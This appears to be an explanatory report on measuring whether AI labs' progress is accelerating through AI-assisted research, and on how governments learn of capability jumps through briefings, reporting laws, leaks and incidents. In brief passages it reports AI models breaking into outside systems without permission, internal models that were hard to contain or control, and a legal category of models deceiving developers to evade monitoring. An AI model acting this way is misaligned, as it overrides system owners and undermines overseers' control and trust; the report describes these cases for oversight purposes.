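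For behaviours that a developer can name, Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasting method to live traffic. The developer would track how likely each real request is to elicit the behaviour, and use the highest probability to estimate how much longer the model could run before the behaviour was likely to appear. The forecast would change as users' requests changed.

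## Detecting faster progress when AI does the research

A user can discover a new skill from one surprising answer, but to detect that a company is improving its models faster than before, someone has to score a series of models on the same scale, date each one, and compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. This comparison matters more now that companies use their models for much of their AI research, because each better model may help them build the next one sooner. If the pace doubled, a dangerous ability that a developer expected in a year would arrive in six months.

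### Why a change of pace takes months to show

Anthropic tracks its progress with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Indexes of this kind use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Every model gets a number for its ability, θ. Every question gets a difficulty, b, and a number, a, for how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the version that Epoch AI used for a mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

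P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1 and the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link it to Epoch AI's public data, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones.

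Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Suppose the pace doubles overnight. Progress then adds 2.27 points a month instead of 1.13, and the models begin to pull away from the old trend line. Suppose also that scores are noisy enough that nobody would be convinced by an excess of less than 4 points (an illustrative figure). The excess grows by 13.6 points a year, so it reaches 4 points after 4/13.6 of a year, or about 3.5 months. Smaller speed-ups take longer:

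| New pace, relative to the old | Excess after six months | Time until the excess is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.0 points | 11.8 months |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 points | 7.1 months |
| 2 times | 6.8 points | 3.5 months |
| 3 times | 13.6 points | 1.8 months |

These are minimum waits, because a developer can score only the models it has finished. If it finishes one every two months, the first model after the 3.5-month mark comes a month later on average. The gains from faster research also take time to reach a finished model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that improvements to pre-training take three to six months to show up.

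A model far above the trend line may be a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level, or it may be the first point on a steeper line. Telling these apart requires results from later models. The gap above the old line stays the same after a one-off jump but grows by 1.13 points a month if the pace has doubled, so it takes another 3.5 months for the two predictions to differ by 4 points.

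Detecting faster progress is difficult even with years of public data, as Epoch AI found in its analysis of April 16, 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each of four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the new growth rate precisely.

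The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how companies have recently been training their models. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to be confident of detecting a change. Its careful confirmation of the speed-up came in April 2026, at least 15 months after the speed-up began in 2024. Epoch AI had examined the trend before, so the speed-up was first noticed earlier than that.

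### What Mythos Preview's score meant

Anthropic faced the same problem with Mythos Preview, which scored about 5.8 points above the company's trend line, or roughly five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. In April, the result depended heavily on which model it chose:

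| Model where the lines meet | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Because there were so few models after the break, Mythos Preview largely determined the second line. The figure of 5.8 also depends on which date is used for the model. The old trend line rises about 1.6 points in the 42 days between the start of internal use and the announcement, so if 5.8 counts from the announcement, counting from internal use would raise it to about 7.4.

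In a passage of its system card that andsoitis posted to a forum, Anthropic attributed the jump to "specific human research advances" made without much help from the AI models then available. It promised to keep watching the trend. Mythos Preview was also a larger class of model than Opus, and a larger model can bring a one-off gain. If either explanation is right, Opus 4.7 should fall near the earlier trend line, and it did.

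Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against a lasting speed-up than it looks. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only 51 days when the company announced Opus 4.7, so Mythos Preview had little time to help with its development. In April, nobody could tell a one-time jump from a new trend, and the only way to find out was to wait for more models.

By November there were more models, including some that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone were still consistent with Mythos Preview being a single step up in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the unreleased ones ruled this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The unreleased models were not far ahead of the public ones. dprkay points out that two of them share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks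 of progress at the new pace. They still helped because each added a data point to the later trend line.

dprkay redrew the data in several ways and found that it also fits a mixture, with a substantial jump at Mythos Preview and then a slope 1.63 times the old one. On that reading the speed-up is real, but part of the apparent doubling comes from the jump. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached about twice that pace only recently. The error bars are wide enough that a single straight line, or a curve that keeps steepening, might also be right.

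The estimated slope barely changed between April and November. Anthropic's calculation with the break at Opus 4.5 gave 28.8 points a year, and dprkay puts METR's later trend at about 29. The first calculation was nearly right seven months early, but it relied mostly on one model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment appeared on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had access to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

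Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It used Anthropic's scores for them and dated each model from the day most employees could use it. This let METR include models that were never released to the public on the same timeline as released ones.

METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval allows only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult tasks are spread along the scale. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up, so the index alone can't establish a doubling.

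The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. It acknowledged too that models were close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

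Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers someone can grade. The team had also seen evidence beyond the index, but METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and point out where a finding depended on that material.

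Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic redacted this information, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of the conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check, according to Brinsa.

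Even without redactions, the evidence might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers do at least have some evidence about METR's independence. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

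The work amounts to about half a year of one person's time, a small amount for such an important question. METR could afford to repeat it. Its *Updates* mention commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). A second assessment would depend on a company agreeing to open its records again.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

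METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. If the pace had doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. If the pace had instead risen to 1.4 times the old one, as METR estimated from all developers' models, it would have been only 1.08 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

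Anthropic's researchers disagree about the cause. Brinsa reports that one told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay quotes a third, who favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had redacted.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation that needs no confidential evidence. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and in both cases the trend looks roughly straight before and after the break. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the change at OpenAI, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. It may simply be large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year later. If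 AI's help had produced a second speed-up on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as the original trend, and they aren't.

This explains the start of Anthropic's speed-up well, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It explains less about October 2026. Training in reasoning could have started the faster trend, and AI's help could then have kept it going as the earlier gains ran out. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives this interpretation of METR's finding. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

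Davidson also thinks that part of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reasoning training, and not only from more research effort. If reasoning training alone caused the speed-up, Anthropic's trend should stay straight or flatten. If AI's help is now the main cause, the trend should steepen as the models improve, unless research gets harder at the same rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

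### From October 2025 to the public finding

Anthropic had published its own view in August, in a Risk Report covering February to July. In the public version, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" in that rating, because models had saturated the best tests.

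METR also read a private version, whose central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 0.4 points a year, far less than the error in a single model's score. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore consistent with its private estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

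Anthropic's scaling policy uses this number as a threshold. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI that automates the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Cotra thought Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while the company said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" it.

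METR had anticipated this weakness in its May 8 review of Anthropic's February report. It objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research. METR added in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic was therefore already looking for a speed-up that winter.

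| Date | Event | Time since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Last month of the old pace in METR's comparison | |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| April 7 | Anthropic publishes Mythos Preview's score and attributes the jump to human research | 5 to 6 months |
| May 8 | METR criticises the case in Anthropic's February report | 6 to 7 months |
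| July 15 | Date of the models that METR later judged had plausibly crossed the threshold | 8 to 9 months |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports a significant speed-up, below a factor of two | 9 to 10 months |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 gives a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz | About 11 months |
| November 5 | METR publishes its estimate of about two | 12 to 13 months |

In the worked example, a doubling took at least about 3.5 months to stand out. Counting from October 2025, that gives February 2026, close to when Mythos Preview appeared. The match is partly luck, since a larger model and a one-off jump may explain much of Mythos Preview's score. Another six months passed before Anthropic told the public that its research was significantly faster. The outside estimate followed 83 days after that, and news outlets reported it the same day, including Scripps News in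 *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

People at Anthropic may have noticed the faster pace well before August, but nobody has published when they first did. It is also unclear when the speed-up began, because METR compared the periods before and after October 2025 without showing that the pace changed in that month. If dprkay is right that progress only recently reached twice the old pace, the public learned of the doubling quickly, and the thirteen months are how long it took to show that a smaller speed-up had happened.

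### Staff surveys

A company could get an earlier warning by watching the research itself instead of waiting for finished models. The simplest way is to ask the researchers. In an informal poll in April with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In October, according to Brinsa, they held an emoji vote in the company's chat system, and their estimates of the speed-up from the best internal model averaged about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

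People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) ran experiments in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). When some of the same developers took part again later, tasks took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, they took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Even a controlled trial thus gave no clear answer, and METR thinks the true gains could be much larger because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out.

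Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter meaning to the April figure. Under a fourfold gain, Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought that such a large gain was very unlikely. A programmer who writes code ten times faster may easily report a tenfold gain, even if they spend most of the week on other things.

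Even an accurate productivity figure would still have to be converted into a pace of progress. In Cotra's conversion, a model's overall capability depends on both training computation and better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double, and three times as fast if the two had contributed equally before.

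Finding better methods takes both people's time and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much effective labour (the square of three). Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to around 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold gain. The 12-fold gain in the October poll is about enough for a doubling by Cotra's conversion but well short of it by Anthropic's, and the poll can't show which conversion is right. Asking the same question every month might still reveal a change, provided the same people responded and what they meant by "faster" didn't drift. In its May review, METR raised similar problems with an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, including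 its sample size and question framing.

### Code volume and the share of research led by AI

Records of work don't depend on opinion, but they may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years. The company warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code without regard to quality. Some of the added code may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do before AI made it easy.

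Tests on research tasks measure AI's contribution to research more directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold in April 2026. These gains are much larger than the change in AECI, because making one program faster removes only one of many delays in building a model. Anthropic published the figures days after filing to go public, when it had an interest in looking productive.

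The most direct measure is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A rise that fast would be hard to miss on a monthly chart, long before benchmark scores began to improve faster. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it could change because the models rated more or less generously, even if the work stayed the same.

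The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If 26% of the work took no time once Claude led it and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if the work that Claude leads was never what delayed the next model. For example, training runs can take weeks however quickly someone sets them up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

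### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in October 2026 and reported no significant one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

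Six months earlier, Anthropic also had one model above its trend and gave a cause other than AI. Google DeepMind's explanation may be correct, as Anthropic's may have been, but a steady index is weak evidence about the most recent months. On Anthropic's old trend, a doubling of the pace in August would have added less than 3 points by mid-October, too little to notice with the 4-point margin used earlier.

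Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His remark is less precise than the October analysis, and the two may refer to different things. AI can be a major factor in each new model without making progress faster than before, if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The models may also have changed between the analysis and the interview, since the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon came only two weeks after Argon. Scores for Carbon and its successors on the same internal index would show whether the trend had changed, and Google DeepMind could publish them without describing its methods.

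## How governments and the public learn of a jump inside a company

A company that notices an unexpected ability, or faster progress, may be the only one to know for weeks or months. Others may find out when the company briefs officials, files a required report, submits the model for testing or publishes a result. They may also find out through a leak, an employee, an accident, or a rival that develops the same ability. US officials learned what Mythos Preview could do mainly because Anthropic chose to tell them.

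### What officials knew about Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic's security staff noticed the model's hacking ability between February 24 and 28, 2026. The Miami Herald reports that company leaders came to see the model as a possible national security risk. Before the limited release on April 7, they briefed senior officials across the US government on how it could be used for attack and defence. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* adds that those briefed included the Commerce Department and CISA, which protects civilian government networks, and that the NSA got access to the model.

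Neither account gives the date of the first briefing. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* describes a phone call about a week before the rollout, in which Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of large technology companies. If officials first heard of the model's abilities on that call, around March 31, the disclosure delay for the US government was 31 to 35 days. The delay was at most 42 days, because the briefings came before April 7. Officials could have read about the model in the news on March 26, when the leak of Anthropic's draft announcement became public.

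The news then took weeks to spread within the government:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| About March 31 | Vance and Bessent speak to company heads | About 35 |
| April 17 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, visits the White House | 52 |
| May 7 and 8 | Anthropic briefs federal agencies' technology chiefs | 72 to 73 |
| Mid-May | Anthropic briefs members of the House Homeland Security Committee | About 80 |
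| June 2 | President Trump signs an order on testing advanced models | 98 |

The April visit was partly about government access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to use the model in federal agencies even as the administration tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to ask Amodei about the model. Afterwards the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

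The people who defend government networks had to wait longer. Anthropic briefed agency CIOs in May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On June 10, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies' technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get and use the model. A single date for when "the government" learned of a jump can therefore be misleading, because the officials who hear first may not be the ones who need to act.

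The administration moved much faster against the next models. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a potential security issue. Finley reports that Anthropic thought the concern didn't justify the order, but complied by disabling both models for all customers. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives protested that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of a useful tool. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that two weeks later the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions.

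### What developers must report

Anthropic told officials about Mythos Preview voluntarily. Current rules may not have required it to do so in February, when its staff first saw what the model could do, because most reporting deadlines start with an incident and none had occurred.

**European Union.** Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice or by other means. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets reporting deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,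 five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the harms listed in the Act (the definition is reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). An ability that a company has discovered but nobody has misused doesn't meet this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the reporting duty for the largest general-purpose models comes from a different article.

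California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The fourth kind could apply before anyone is hurt, but it depends on what a model has done, and a model can be very good at hacking without deceiving anyone.

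New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to her office's announcement, large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. California usually allows 15 days. In both states, these deadlines apply only when there is an incident to report.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who learns of it |
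|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU's AI Office |
| SB 53, incidents | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority |
| SB 53, internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | State emergency office, in confidence |
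| SB 53, new models | Making the model available to third parties | Before or at the same time | The public |
| RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New York State |

These incident deadlines limit how long a company can take to disclose an incident after discovering it, but not how long it takes to discover it. Even if a law had covered Opus 4.6's break-in, the seven months before Anthropic noticed it would not have counted toward a deadline that starts on discovery.

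### Duties that a discovery might trigger

A few rules could alert a government to a new ability without an incident. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Suppose a company files at the end of each quarter and finds a new ability on February 24. If it finishes its assessment by March 31, the state learns of the ability after 35 days. If it just misses that date, the state may not learn of it until June 30, after 126 days.

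The summary might also leave the ability out. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law doesn't require anyone to tell the state about an engineer's discovery until it becomes part of a formal risk assessment.

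A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to third parties, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. Customers' testing of Mythos Preview in March therefore probably didn't require a report, but giving the model to Project Glasswing's members in April, when Anthropic published the system card, probably did. A company that never lets outsiders use a model doesn't have to publish this report, even if its staff use the model every day.

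The EU's AI Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk", which usually depends on how much computation went into training it. Officials can learn from this notice that a powerful model exists or is on its way, but not what it will be good at.

The code also requires companies to update their safety report on a released model if they have reason to think the report no longer justifies the risk. One such reason is a material change in the model's abilities through new tools or more computation per answer. Of these rules, this one comes closest to a duty triggered by a discovery, and it suits gains that people find after release by improving the scaffolding. It would not have applied to Mythos Preview in February, because the first report isn't due until a model goes on the EU market.

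### Giving the government time before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on June 2, calls for a voluntary framework for giving the federal government early access to AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

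News reports often describe this as a month before public release, but trusted partners may get a model well before the public does. The length of the window was also in dispute. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Counting back from the release of Mythos Preview to its partners on April 7 gives these dates:

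| Length of window | Earliest government access to Mythos Preview | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | March 24 | 28 |
| 30 days | March 8 | 12 |
| 90 days | January 7 | Before it began |

The window is counted back from a planned release, so discovering an ability doesn't open it. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, there is no release to count from. Only hacking abilities make a model covered, so a jump in biology or automated AI research wouldn't count, although the government might notice one while testing the model for something else.

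Outsiders can't easily check how well the framework works. The administration finalised it around August 3, two months after the order, but an official gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). An NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

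The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, deals with oversight inside companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The internal team and the auditor report to the committee, and no layer includes a report to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

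In December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor might still discover that a company has missed or played down an ability. More people would then know about it, but the accord would not require them to tell anyone outside the company.

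### Results from models that outsiders can't use

The public sometimes learns of a hidden model from the model's output. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They must have started by September 4, so OpenAI had the ability by then, and it may have had it long before trying this problem.

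If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they used about 100 years of agent time. The proof therefore showed what OpenAI's model could do with an enormous amount of computation, which few outsiders could afford even if they had the same model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute makes it harder to judge how much the agents came up with themselves, but it doesn't affect the proof's correctness, which a computer has checked.

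The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, was another public sign of what unreleased systems could do. The problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Such proofs are unusually good evidence because outsiders can check them without access to the model or the company's records.

But companies choose which results to publish, and proving a famous theorem is good publicity. A company whose model had learned to design dangerous viruses would have strong reasons to keep the evidence private. Published results are therefore likely to reveal hidden progress in mathematics sooner than in the fields that worry governments most.

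### What employees and accidents reveal

Employees can reveal concerns that their company hasn't announced. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

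Like the March leak of Anthropic's draft, the article told the public of a large gap between internal and public models but gave no measurements. It also didn't say when staff made their first observations, so nobody can use it to calculate how long disclosure took.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list journalists as recipients. Such a report could warn officials before any incident, though an employee who had only found a surprising new skill in a model might struggle to meet the law's standard.

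Accidents can also reveal abilities, especially when a model affects somebody else's computers. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The signatories of the September accord agreed that companies should ensure their models don't do this. Mascellino connects that wording to these disclosures, the first of which Anthropic made on July 30, 61 days before the signing. Public incidents can lead to action quickly, but only after a model has done something it shouldn't have.

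### How Washington noticed DeepSeek

American officials can't count on a briefing from a foreign company. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. According to DeepSeek's own paper, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, and OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2%. OpenAI had first previewed o1 only 130 days earlier.

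On January 27, seven days after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day.

DeepSeek had already released a preview of R1 on November 20, 2024, 68 days before Trump's remark. In late December it published a paper on V3, the model it built R1 from, which put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure helped alarm investors a month later, though it left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Specialists had noticed the preview and the paper, and intelligence agencies may have as well, but the fall in share prices made DeepSeek news for everyone else.

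A careful official evaluation took much longer. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025, 253 days after R1's release. CAISI found that they lagged behind the best American models. R1 was relatively easy to evaluate because anyone could download it. If DeepSeek had kept R1 for its own use, foreign governments would have had to rely on spying, published results, or clues such as chip purchases.

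R1 also shows why a company can't count on keeping an ability to itself. A rival may reach the same point within months and publish how it got there. The public can then infer from the rival's release roughly what the first company could do earlier.

### Secrecy and the case for earlier notice

Developers have some good reasons to delay disclosure. Publishing unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found would have helped attackers. Early reports of an ability can also be wrong, as Anthropic found when it followed up staff claims about the model's research contributions. Developers also have commercial reasons to wait, since competitors would learn from news of a breakthrough what is possible and might pick up hints about how to do it. A Bloomberg Government editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), praised Anthropic for withholding the model while it briefed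 the government and worked with partners to fix flaws.

Whether withholding a model helps defenders depends on how soon attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who can't get the same ability another way. A state might steal the weights or use a rival's model, while a small hospital has to wait. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restricting the model can delay defenders more than attackers.

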